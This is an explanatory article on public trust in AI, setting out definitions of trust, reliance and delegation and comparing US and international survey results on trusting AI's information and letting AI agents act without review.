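# How far the public trusts AI, and why people hand tasks to it anyway

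## What it means to trust an AI system, to rely on it and to delegate to it

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is people's readiness to depend on computer systems that answer questions, write text, give advice or carry out tasks. Pollsters study it by asking people, while psychologists and engineers also watch what people do when a machine offers to help. The two kinds of result can be hard to reconcile. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll of US adults, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 51% said they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, while 3% thought they could trust AI-generated information almost all of the time.

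In two widely cited accounts of trust, one from engineering and one from the study of organisations, people can use a thing without trusting it. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at the university, called the contradiction between use and trust striking, but under these accounts it is not a contradiction.

### Attitude and act

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which covers autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. A person trusts an agent, human or machine, when she expects it to help her reach a goal in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. A pilot trusts the autopilot if she expects it to hold its course, and relies on it if she switches it on and leaves it on.

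They connect trust to reliance with a sequence borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about a system (for example, that it has held altitude on every flight so far) shape an attitude towards it, the attitude helps to form an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Workload, the effort of engaging the system, the perceived risk and the person's confidence in her own skill also affect the intention, alongside trust. A shortage of time or a mistake in the settings can then block the act. They therefore write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An exhausted clerk may hand a report to a system she has doubts about, and a colleague who thinks highly of the same system may write his own report because he is quicker without it.

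People can rely on an automated system too much or too little. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In another, paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and risked losing their benefits. Calibration is the degree to which a person's trust or reliance matches the system's reliability. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Low trust is therefore not a defect in itself, since someone who only sometimes trusts a system that often errs may have judged it well.

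The second account comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. In the paper's example, a supervisor may be willing to let an employee handle an important account, but she takes a risk only when she hands it over.

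Mayer and colleagues also propose that a person takes that step when her trust in the other party exceeds the risk she perceives in the situation. This partly explains how people can use AI a lot while trusting it little. Someone with modest trust in a chatbot may ask it who directed a film but refuse to ask it about the dose of a heart drug, because she trusts it the same amount in both cases but sees more risk in the second.

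Mayer and colleagues count monitoring as a sign that the truster has not taken the risk, and they recommend that researchers score it in reverse. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, past a certain threshold, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust that person. A student who asks a chatbot about the French Revolution and then reads the pages it links to has used AI for research but has shown little trust in it.

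Scholars disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine in the full sense. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to parties whom the truster perceives as acting by their own will. The philosopher Annette Baier held that trust, unlike mere reliance, leaves a person open to betrayal, and a broken alarm clock disappoints its owner without betraying her. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own, but they point out that it embodies its designers' intentions and that people tend to attribute motives to machines with human traits such as speech. The distinction matters in polling, because a person who says she distrusts AI may doubt a program's accuracy or the motives of the company that sells it.

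### Trust to do what?

Trust usually has three parts: a truster, a trusted party and a task. The political theorist Russell Hardin wrote it as "A trusts B to do X", and Mayer and colleagues insist that anyone who asks "Do you trust them?" should add "to do what?" Their example is an employee whom a firm trusts to do technical analysis but not to make first contact with an important customer, because ability in one domain does not carry over to another.

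The question "Do you trust AI?" specifies who is doing the trusting, but not what is trusted or for which task. A respondent might be thinking of a chatbot, a bank's fraud filter, a driverless car or the firm behind any of these, and of any task from drafting a birthday message to reading a scan. Two people who give the same answer may have different systems and tasks in mind. Lee and See's term for the missing detail is functional specificity, the degree to which a person's trust is tied to particular functions of a system rather than to the system as a whole. In research on trust between people, they found no reliable relationship between general trust and trust in a specific person, so a general answer about AI may be a poor guide to how someone feels about a particular product on her phone.

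According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, the philosopher Karen Jones objects that the three-part scheme misses "basal trust", a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines. If something comparable exists for technology, asking people about AI in general might reveal a real background sense of ease or unease that questions about single tasks would miss. But this would not show which tasks they are prepared to hand over.

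Unconditional trust in an AI system is a willingness to accept what it says or does in any task, without checking and without a human able to step in. People rarely trust even one another completely, and Mayer and colleagues reserve the phrase "blind trust" for those who repeatedly trust in situations that most people would agree do not warrant it. Even the most trusting answer in Quinnipiac's poll does not express unconditional trust, because it concerns information rather than actions, the word "almost" leaves room for error, and a person can give that answer and still check what she reads.

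### Four steps of handover

Delegation means giving an AI system a task to carry out or a decision to make, whether or not anyone checks the result later. It comes in degrees. For example, a driver whose car insurance is about to run out could delegate some or all of the work of arranging cover.

At the first step, AI informs. She asks a chatbot how the policies on offer differ, reads its summary and makes her own choice. At the second, AI recommends. The chatbot names one policy, and she decides whether to buy it. At the third, AI acts after approval. She now uses an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as making purchases as well as answer questions. It fills in the forms but pays only after she approves. At the fourth, AI acts without review. The agent renews or switches the policy every year, and she finds out from her bank statement.

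Suppose the cheapest policy does not cover her son, who also drives the car. At the first step she is still comparing policies and has a fair chance of noticing. At the second she will notice if she reads the one policy the chatbot picked. At the third she will notice if the approval screen lists the drivers and she checks it. At the fourth she may find out only after her son has had an accident. She relies on the system at every step, but her chances to catch its error become fewer and come later.

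Engineers have described automation in steps like these for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the approach back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added a second dimension, the type of work the machine takes over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or implementing an action. The four steps of the insurance example combine the two ideas, since they follow the work from information to action and also take into account whether a human still has a say.

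*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The last two are closest to the third and fourth steps. The agent contacts an approver when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent. An observer can read the activity logs and use an emergency off switch, but can't otherwise take part. The paper lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open design problem. The insurance example illustrates this problem, since a driver who clicks yes without reading is formally at the third step but in practice at the fourth. Overreliance can also occur at lower levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists it as a risk for people who use AI at level 1 of a comparable scale.

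A person can let an agent act without review and still not trust it unconditionally. The driver may let the agent renew her insurance but give it no access to her pension. She may have set a price limit, and she can cancel. Even the observer in the five-level scheme can switch the agent off.

Lee and See write that, in most cases, people must rely on automation before their trust in it can grow. If a system only supplies information, people can judge it without relying on it; the driver can compare the chatbot's summary with the insurers' own pages. But if a system acts for her, she cannot see how well it does so until she lets it. People also tend to monitor a highly trusted system less often, so their trust may keep growing even if the system sometimes fails. Small initial differences in who is willing to try a system can therefore become large ones.

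### What people say and what they do

Stated trust is the trust people report in surveys or questionnaires. Revealed trust is what researchers infer from behaviour, such as following AI advice or letting a system act unchecked. Raees and Papangelis make nearly the same distinction between "perceived" and "demonstrated" trust.

People's use of an AI system may not show that they trust it. A customer types her complaint to a chatbot because the company has closed its telephone line. A translator starts from a machine draft because her employer ordered her to. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly, and Mayer and colleagues make the general point that a lack of alternatives can lead people to cooperate without trust. Use is also weak evidence of trust when the stakes are low. Someone who cooks a recipe from a chatbot risks only a bad dinner,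 so we can infer almost nothing about whether she would rely on one for her tax return. Outside protection also makes trust harder to infer. If the bank refunds mistaken purchases, a shopper who lets an AI agent buy for her may be trusting the bank rather than the agent.

People sometimes take a risk without noticing it. Mayer and colleagues draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguishes trust from confidence. Trust requires a person to see that they might be disappointed and choose to go ahead anyway. Someone who leaves the house each morning without a weapon, and never considers the alternative, has confidence. Much the same is true of a person who reads an AI-written summary at the top of a page of search results without wondering who or what wrote it.

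Trust and reliance are also hard to measure. If a doctor diagnoses pneumonia and a diagnostic system gives the same result, the doctor may have followed the system or reached the diagnosis alone. Raees and Papangelis warn that agreement by itself cannot separate the two. Nor does failing to use a system necessarily show distrust, since a person may trust it but have no need of it or no time to set it up.

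Behaviour is better evidence of trust when the person had another option, knew that she could lose something, and could have checked but did not. Few sources of evidence meet all three conditions. Surveys can reach a cross-section of a whole country, but they record stated trust and the use people remember or admit, not what they actually do. In experiments on reliance, the researcher knows the right answer and can see when people follow a wrong one, but the setting is artificial and the participants are often novices at the task. Usage records, such as logs of chatbot conversations, show which tasks people hand over and whether they intervene along the way. They do not show why, or what happens to the answer after the conversation ends. Studies of particular industries can cover behaviour with money, health or safety at stake, though a company, not the person who bears the risk, may have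 made the decision to use AI.

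## How many people say they trust AI without reservation

The main US polls on trust have no question about unconditional trust. The closest question is about trusting AI for information, and between 3% and 5% of adults give the strongest answer. Questions about letting AI act vary more in wording. In several, about one person in ten say they would let AI make a purchase or a serious decision without review.

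### Trust in what AI says

In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 5 percent of adults said they had "a lot of trust" when asked, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,090 adults from 7 to 9 November 2025 through AmeriSpeak, a panel it recruits at random from US households. Because so few people had "a lot of trust", NORC combined them with those who had "some trust" for the rest of its analysis, and its breakdowns by age and income do not show them separately.

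On 4 December 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,287 US adults online. The respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample, and YouGov weighted their answers to match the adult population. Again 5% said they trusted AI "a lot", this time to provide information or make recommendations.

Between 19 and 23 March 2026, Quinnipiac University called random landline and mobile numbers and asked 1,397 adults how much of the time they thought they "can trust the information generated by AI". Three percent said "almost all of the time", the strongest of the four answers. The share was no higher than 5% in any group that Quinnipiac tabulated, whether by age, party, sex, education, income or how much people felt they knew about AI.

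A two-point difference between samples of this size is hard to distinguish from chance. The questions also differed slightly, since NORC and YouGov asked how much people trust AI, while Quinnipiac asked how often they can trust it. People can reject the top answer and still think fairly highly of AI. Someone who thinks a chatbot gets nine answers in ten right, for example, might well pick "most of the time" from Quinnipiac's list.

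Other wordings give similar results. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 1,690 US adults said whether they agreed with the statement "I trust AI tools to give me accurate information". Strong agreement ranged from 3% among those aged 65 and over to 9% among those aged 30 to 49. The wording closest to "without reservation" comes from the travel company Booking.com. According to TravelMole's *Booking.com Global AI Sentiment Report* (2025), 6% of more than 37,000 people in 33 markets said they fully trusted AI. This was the company's research into its own market, not an independent poll.

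### Trust in what AI does

Fewer people trust AI to act than to provide information. On 8 December 2025 YouGov asked a separate sample of 1,187 US adults how much they trusted AI systems to "go beyond providing information and make decisions and/or take actions". Eighteen percent trusted them at least somewhat, and 53% did not. Four days earlier, 31% had trusted AI at least somewhat to provide information. YouGov did not publish the share of Americans who trusted AI "a lot" to act. When it asked British adults the same question, 1% said "a lot" and 13% said "somewhat". Those figures add up to 14%, but the summary at the top of YouGov's article gives the total as 18%.

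In the US survey, YouGov also gave people a list of tasks and asked which they would not trust AI with, even in principle. Sixty-eight percent ruled out letting it act on their behalf unless they reviewed each action, and 63% ruled out letting it make political decisions. More than a third ruled out even planning travel or refereeing sports. Ten percent said they would not rule out any task.

Those 10% come closest to trusting AI across every task, and they are twice as numerous as the people who trust its information "a lot". But someone who thinks AI might one day be fit for any job can rule nothing out in principle and still check everything it tells her today. The 32% who did not rule out unreviewed action would not necessarily welcome it either. Some of them may have left the box empty, so the 18% from the direct question is a better guide.

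Trust also varied by industry in YouGov's survey, but no industry had more people who trusted AI than distrusted it. In leisure and entertainment, 31% trusted AI and 31% distrusted it. In both dining and technology, distrust exceeded trust by four points. In health and personal care, 23% trusted AI and 46% distrusted it. Financial services came last, at 19% and 48%. YouGov reported in a separate article on finance that 5% still trusted AI "a lot" in that industry, the same share as for information in general. A small group may give the strongest answer whatever the subject.

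General caution about money does not seem to explain the result for finance. Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* describes a study by Gallup and the investment firm Edward Jones in which 79% of Americans had confidence in financial advisors, but fewer than 30% trusted AI for financial guidance.

Within an industry, trust depends heavily on how much a task hands over to AI. YouGov asked about particular tasks in finance and shopping. The table sorts some of the answers by the four steps of handover.

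| Task | Step | Would trust AI with it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare prices across stores | Informs | 65% |
| Flag unusual transactions | Informs | 56% |
| Compare financial products | Informs | 51% |
| Recommend products | Recommends | 44% |
| Move money with approval | Acts after approval | 16% |
| Place orders | Acts (approval not mentioned) | 14% |
| Make financial decisions automatically | Acts without review | 10% |

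Trust falls most sharply when AI moves from advising to acting, and the drop is steeper among older people. Sixty-six percent of baby boomers would trust AI to compare prices, but 12% would trust it to place an order. For Generation Z (the youngest adults), the figures are 51% and 20%. Although young adults are more open to AI in general, Generation Z is the least willing to let it watch for unusual transactions.

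In late June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 US adult citizens from its opt-in panel what they would let AI do without human review or oversight. No task on the list had majority support. The most acceptable were negotiating the price of a major purchase and handling phone calls and messages, each of which 28% would definitely or probably allow. 65% would definitely not let AI fly a passenger plane they were on, and 57% would definitely not let it drive their family on the highway. Among people who use AI at least daily, 52% would let it negotiate for them, compared with 8% of those who never use it.

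A quarter of YouGov's respondents would let AI decide, without human oversight, whether they got a mortgage or loan. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on loans, hiring, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. The Rutgers researchers surveyed 5,154 adults online in July 2026, using quotas rather than a random sample. They also let people answer that AI could assist without making the final decision, and 34% chose this for hiring. Some of the people who told YouGov they would "probably" accept an unsupervised decision might well have chosen that option if YouGov had offered it.

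### Agents that buy, book and pay

Most people who shop with AI are confident in its recommendations, but few would let it buy gifts without their approval. The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping* covers a survey by the marketing company Zeta of 2,000 US adults who already use AI when they shop, 92% of whom were confident in its recommendations. When asked about letting AI buy holiday gifts within a budget, 9% said they would let it buy without reviewing each purchase, 50% would let it buy if they approved each purchase first, and 40% would rather complete the purchase themselves.

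Travel is similar. In a survey that PPC Land reported, 43% of Americans were comfortable with an AI assistant booking travel under their supervision. Only 12% were comfortable with it booking automatically, even within a budget and preferences they had set, and 82% were uncomfortable.

Approval made much less difference in YouGov's finance questions, where 16% would trust AI to move money with approval and 10% would trust it to decide automatically. This may be because a bank transfer is harder to undo than a hotel booking, or because Zeta questioned only people who already shop with AI, while YouGov questioned the general public. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* covers a survey of 2,026 US adults in October 2026 for SEON, which sells fraud prevention. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details, even to complete a purchase they had requested.

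Several other surveys put the share who would let an agent buy on its own at around one in ten:

- In PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales*, more than half of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, and 6% would let it make a purchase on its own.
- The research firm Gartner (2026) asked 322 US consumers in January about lower-stakes goods such as household supplies. At most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision in any category, while 31% would let it narrow the choice of household supplies.
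- In an Accenture survey that Chain Store Age covered, 9% would let an agent shop and pay for them. Another option was for the agent to choose within set limits and leave the payment to the customer, and 32% were willing to accept that.

Some figures for shopping are far higher. Russell reports in *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption* that 39% of Americans trust AI agents to make everyday purchases for them. According to Chain Store Age, 38% of respondents to a Visa survey were comfortable with AI completing a purchase, and 27% with AI spending autonomously without limits. The highest figure comes from the marketing agency Croud, which found that 69% of Americans would let AI buy something for them without their approving the individual transaction, as ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported in August.

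These numbers conflict less than they appear to, because people can agree to "something" while allowing very little. Croud's 69% can include someone who would let an agent reorder dishwasher tablets and nothing else, and who could truthfully tell Zeta that she wants to approve each gift. The same pattern appears within Visa's single sample, where six in ten would not let AI spend any amount without approval, which leaves up to four in ten who would let it spend at least a little. When a survey doesn't mention a limit or an approval step, people may also assume that one exists. Most of these surveys come from companies that sell services to retailers, banks or advertisers, so I would put little weight on any one percentage. But the low figures come from several sponsors, and they recur when the question makes clear that nobody will check.

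### Does wanting a human there show distrust?

Quinnipiac's interviewers asked people what they would prefer to rely on if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Eighty-one percent chose the AI and a human together, 14% a human alone and 3% the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, interpreted the wish for a human second opinion as reflecting the lack of trust in AI throughout the poll.

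That interpretation has some merit. If the AI is more accurate, a human who can overrule it may turn a correct reading into a wrong one. A patient who fully accepted that the AI was more accurate, and cared only about accuracy, would need a reason to let a human overrule it.

It can make sense to want a radiologist as well as a more accurate AI, because the AI still makes mistakes and the radiologist may catch them. Suppose the AI misses 5 tumours in every 100 and the radiologist misses 10. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same tumour only once in 200 cases. A hospital that followed up whenever either of them raised the alarm would then miss far fewer tumours than with the AI alone, but it would have more false alarms. The benefit shrinks if the two tend to miss the same tumours. Quinnipiac's respondents did not have to work any of this out to choose both, because the interviewer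 did not tell them that the combination would be slower, more expensive or less accurate than the AI alone.

Accountability is another reason. A radiologist can explain her reading to the patient, order another scan and answer for a mistake. The poll did not ask about this, but surveys on shopping suggest that these things matter to people. When SEON asked what would increase trust in AI agents, human support when something goes wrong came first, at 50%, followed by the ability to reverse mistakes, at 42%. In a survey that Retail Dive reported, about a third of American millennials would let an agent buy items within a $250 budget. That rose to 42% if they could return the items within seven days, so most would still refuse.

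Respondents may also not have believed the premise. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Americans still think AI performs worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including giving medical advice. Someone who thinks this may give her usual opinion of AI even when the question says "if it were proven". O'Neill would then be right that the answer shows distrust, but it would be distrust of AI's competence, not a refusal to rely on a machine she believed to be better.

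The 81% who chose a human and AI together could have had any of these motives. The 14% who wanted a human alone are harder to explain without distrust, because the combination would have given them a second check and a person to hold responsible, and the question described the AI as the more accurate reader. A pollster could learn more about the majority by telling respondents that the combination makes more mistakes than the AI alone and seeing how many still choose it.

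Quinnipiac also asked about work, without offering a combination. Eighty percent would be unwilling to have a job where an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule, and 15% would be willing. Accuracy is a less obvious explanation here, since a schedule doesn't have a correct answer the way a scan does. Workers may want someone who can make an exception when their child is ill, or someone they can argue with.

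YouGov's June survey suggests that having no human boss troubles people more than having AI set their schedules. Only 31% of American workers said they would definitely not let AI assign their daily tasks and set their schedule. More ruled out letting it decide on a raise or promotion (49%) or on whether to lay off them or a coworker (61%). The 31% leaves out people who would "probably" refuse, so it isn't directly comparable to Quinnipiac's 80%. Even so, assigning tasks and setting schedules, the duties Quinnipiac gave its AI supervisor, were the ones the fewest workers ruled out.

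### How many people refuse AI altogether

Far more people choose the least trusting answer about AI's information than the most trusting one. In separate surveys, 19% told NORC and 22% told YouGov that they had no trust in it at all, and 27% told Quinnipiac that they could hardly ever trust it. Most of this distrust comes from people who use AI little or not at all. In NORC's survey, 43% of those who never use AI in their personal lives had no trust in its information, compared with 2% of daily users.

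People who don't trust information from AI at all may still accept its help with a particular job, and few refuse outright when the job is modest or a human stays involved. Only 14% wanted to keep AI away from their medical scans, and about two-thirds would trust it to compare prices. Even in SEON's survey, which asked about the harder case of AI agents that act, only 23% said nothing would increase their trust.

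Most Americans neither trust AI without reservation nor reject it outright. They would accept its help on conditions, usually that it only gives advice or that a person approves what it does. The main exception is decisions about people's lives. Between 45% and 54% of respondents to Rutgers University's survey said that AI should not be used at all in hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority, even to assist the person deciding.

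## How trust differs between countries and over time

Trust in AI varies widely between countries, so Americans' answers are a poor guide to the rest of the world. In the largest international survey on the subject, 41% of Americans were willing to trust AI, compared with 79% of Nigerians and 25% of Finns. In several surveys, people in emerging economies report more trust than people in rich ones, though sampling may exaggerate the gap. Trends over time are harder to interpret because trust in AI, worry about it and trust in the companies behind it have not followed the same pattern.

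### The 47-country study

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 adults online for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). They questioned about a thousand people in each of 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, helped fund the study, but the researchers state that they conducted it independently.

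They define trust much as Mayer and colleagues do, as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, based on positive expectations of how it will operate. They measure it with seven questions, including questions about how willing people are to rely on information from an AI system, to share information about themselves so that a system can do something for them, and to "trust AI systems".

The researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of four subjects and described it before asking about trust. Fifty-two percent were willing to trust AI in healthcare, 45% AI in general, 44% generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request) and 42% AI in hiring and promotion. The descriptions of healthcare and hiring left the decision with a doctor or a manager, so these figures are weak evidence of how much people trust AI that acts alone.

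Across all four subjects, 46% were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. The study's summary describes 54% of people as "wary" of trusting AI, which includes the 19% in the middle. The 46% includes people who were only "somewhat willing", so it can't be compared with the 5% of Americans who told NORC they had "a lot of trust" in AI's information.

People rated AI's abilities more highly than its safety. Sixty-five percent agreed that AI systems produce accurate output and provide a helpful service, while 52% agreed that they are safe, secure and ethically sound. In Finland, half considered AI helpful but only a third considered it safe. This gap may be one reason people use AI they are reluctant to trust. Two-thirds of the whole sample used it deliberately at least every few months.

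### Where trust is high and where it is low

In emerging economies, as the International Monetary Fund classifies them, 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. But the figure was 54% in Norway, an advanced economy, and 41% in Poland, an emerging one, the same as in the United States.

The public relations firm Edelman found a similar pattern with a different question. In October 2025, it asked about 1,000 people in each of five countries to rate their trust in AI on a nine-point scale, and it counted the top four points as trust (*Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads*, 2025). The table compares its results with those of Gillespie and colleagues for the same countries.

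| Country | Willing to trust AI (47-country study) | Trust AI (Edelman) | Use AI at least every few months (47-country study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 68% | 87% | 89% |
| Brazil | 55% | 67% | 82% |
| United Kingdom | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| United States | 41% | 32% | 53% |
| Germany | 32% | 39% | 51% |

China ranks first and Brazil second in both surveys, well ahead of Germany, Britain and the United States. Germany ranks last in one survey and third in the other. The broad division between the two groups of countries is therefore more reliable than any single country's rank.

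Edelman also found that people who trusted AI were more willing to delegate to it, though the survey recorded stated intentions rather than observed behaviour. On average across the five countries, 67% of those who trusted AI said they would be comfortable letting it handle their finances in the near future, compared with 11% of those who distrusted it. For major purchases, the figures were 66% and 12%.

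### Why people in emerging economies report more trust

One explanation is that people in poorer countries have more to gain from AI. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI can fill gaps in services, for example where doctors are scarce, and that new technology matters more to these countries' economic development. In their survey, 82% of people in emerging economies had experienced or observed benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced economies.

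Expected benefits can't fully explain the differences in trust, however. Chileans and Colombians expected as much benefit from AI as Egyptians did (an average of 3.9 on a five-point scale) and slightly more than the Chinese (3.7). Yet trust averaged 4.0 in Chile and Colombia, the midpoint of a seven-point scale, compared with 4.9 in Egypt and 5.0 in China.

Trust in institutions fits the pattern in these four countries better. When Gillespie and colleagues asked whether current laws and safeguards were enough to make AI safe, respondents averaged 5.1 out of 7 in Egypt and 5.2 in China, but 4.0 in both Chile and Colombia. Trust in institutions may also help explain differences among rich countries. Norway and Singapore have unusually high trust in AI for advanced economies, and most people there are confident that their government will develop and use AI in the public interest.

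Gillespie and colleagues compared the explanations in a statistical model of the whole sample. The strongest predictor of trust was an institutional factor, which combined people's belief in the safeguards with their confidence in the governments, companies and other bodies that develop and use AI. It had a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and -0.08 for perceived risks.

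The model probably overstates the importance of institutions. Being confident that companies and governments will use AI in the public's interest is close to trusting AI, so the two answers are bound to go together. People also gave both answers in the same questionnaire at the same time. Confidence in institutions might produce trust in AI, but a good experience with a chatbot might also improve someone's opinion of the company that built it. The researchers warn against inferring causes.

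A separate survey by the polling company Ipsos gives the institutional explanation mixed support. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review, Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The highest shares were in Singapore (81%) and Indonesia (76%). But in Hungary only 33% trusted the government to do this, although 54% were willing to trust AI in the 47-country study. People in Argentina and Colombia had little confidence in their governments' use of AI when Gillespie and colleagues asked, yet more than 60% in each country told Ipsos that they trusted the government to regulate it.

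Another possible explanation is that people come to trust AI by using it. In the 47-country study, individuals who used AI more often tended to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.48. But there are large exceptions among countries. In Lithuania, 69% used AI at least every few months and 34% were willing to trust it, whereas in Hungary 50% used it and 54% were willing to trust it.

Trust in AI may depend more on what people get out of it than on how often they use it. Edelman found that in Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States, trust was 36 to 45 points higher among people who said generative AI had helped them understand complex ideas than among those who said it had made no difference. But people who already trusted AI may also have been more willing to say it had helped them.

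The gap could also come from differences in how people answer questionnaires, but a greater readiness to say yes in emerging economies would not by itself explain it. People there should then report more of every feeling about AI, including worry. Gillespie and colleagues found that 82% of people in emerging economies felt optimistic about AI, compared with 61% in advanced economies, but only 56% felt worried, compared with 64%.

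A habit of giving favourable answers would fit these results, because it would raise reported optimism and lower reported worry. It would also affect answers about subjects other than AI. On Edelman's (2026) general index of trust in institutions, developing countries average 66 and developed countries 49. That 17-point gap is close to the 18-point gap in willingness to trust AI. People in developing countries may trust institutions more, or they may be more reluctant to criticise them to a pollster. Evidence of what people in each country let AI do would help to distinguish between these explanations.

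Sampling also makes the size of the gap less certain. Online panels in poorer countries miss many people who are poor, rural or less educated. In the 47-country study, 87% of the Indian sample and 78% of the Nigerian sample had a university degree, compared with 56% of the American sample. Across all countries, 52% of graduates were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% of non-graduates, so samples with too many graduates would overstate trust.

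Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries remained when they controlled for age and education. But these controls cannot account for the views of people without internet access. Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, avoided this problem in its 2025 survey on AI regulation by interviewing people face to face in India, Nigeria and eight other countries. A face-to-face survey about trust in AI itself would give a better estimate of the differences between countries.

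### Did trust fall after ChatGPT?

Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed 17 of the countries in their study in late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and repeated some of the questions in 2024. Over those two years, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who saw them as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. The share who felt worried rose from 49% to 62%. Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries, with the largest drop in Japan, from 43% to 21%.

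These figures are narrower than the 46%, because they leave out generative AI, which the 2022 survey did not cover, and concern reliance rather than the full set of trust questions. They still show trust falling while use rose. In the United States, the share of employees who used AI at work at all grew from 37% to 66%, while their average trust in AI for work rose only from 4.1 to 4.2 out of 7. Gillespie and colleagues think that people have learned more about AI's errors by using it. If so, the fall could mean that people's trust is better calibrated, although a survey of attitudes can't show whether people now trust AI when they should.

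Edelman, by contrast, found that trust in AI rose between November 2023 and October 2025, by 14 points in Brazil, 10 in Britain, 9 in China, 6 in Germany and 2 in the United States. Edelman's period began a year later, so the two results could both be right if trust dropped soon after ChatGPT appeared and then recovered. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) offers some support for this, since it describes a sudden shift in attitudes between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and little movement since.

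That reconciliation does not work for every question. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in Germany and France became less inclined between 2022 and 2024 to say that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. But according to Stanford HAI, the share who told Ipsos that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025, by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France. The questions probably measure different opinions, because a recovery large enough to explain both results would have had to happen within months. Ipsos asks about products and services, which may bring to mind a translation app, while many of Gillespie and colleagues' respondents were thinking about AI that helps to choose a treatment or a job applicant.

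Optimism and anxiety about AI have both risen in the Ipsos surveys. Across about 30 countries, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The share who said these products made them nervous rose by two or three points over the same year, to 52%. Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 points.

Ipsos (2026) found that the share of people excited about AI was almost equal to the share nervous about it, and many people were both. A person can expect AI to save her time and still fear what it will do to her job. People under 35 were the most likely to feel either emotion, with 56% excited and 52% nervous.

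The rise in anxiety may already have stopped. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that an average of 50% of people across 32 countries were nervous about AI in 2026, slightly below the previous year's figure, though the list of countries had changed. In Britain, 62% were nervous and 29% excited. Edelman had nevertheless measured a ten-point rise in trust there, so nervousness about AI is evidently a poor measure of distrust in it.

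### The United States since 2023

Trust in AI itself has barely changed in the United States. Edelman measured a two-point rise between 2023 and 2025, which is within the margin of error for samples of 1,000.

Trust in the businesses that use AI has changed more. In 2026, 27% of Americans told Gallup that they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Trust had risen gradually over the previous two years, and it remained higher than in 2023 and 2024. The drop was steepest among adults under 30. The share of them with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20%, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

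Opinions about harm shifted more sharply. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Young people were again an exception. Among them, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, so they went from being less negative than the country as a whole to being more negative.

Americans' view of AI's competence improved slightly between 2023 and 2026, though the period ended with more of them seeing harm and fewer trusting businesses to use it. The share who told Gallup that AI performs worse than people at driving, financial advice and medical advice fell by five to seven points. Jobs may be part of the reason for the more negative views, since 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier.

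Worry about AI among adults as a whole has barely changed over the past year. In late June 2026, 52% told Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, compared with 50% in June 2025. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 10% to 9%. Changes this small could be due to chance. Among young adults, however, worry has kept rising, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb*.

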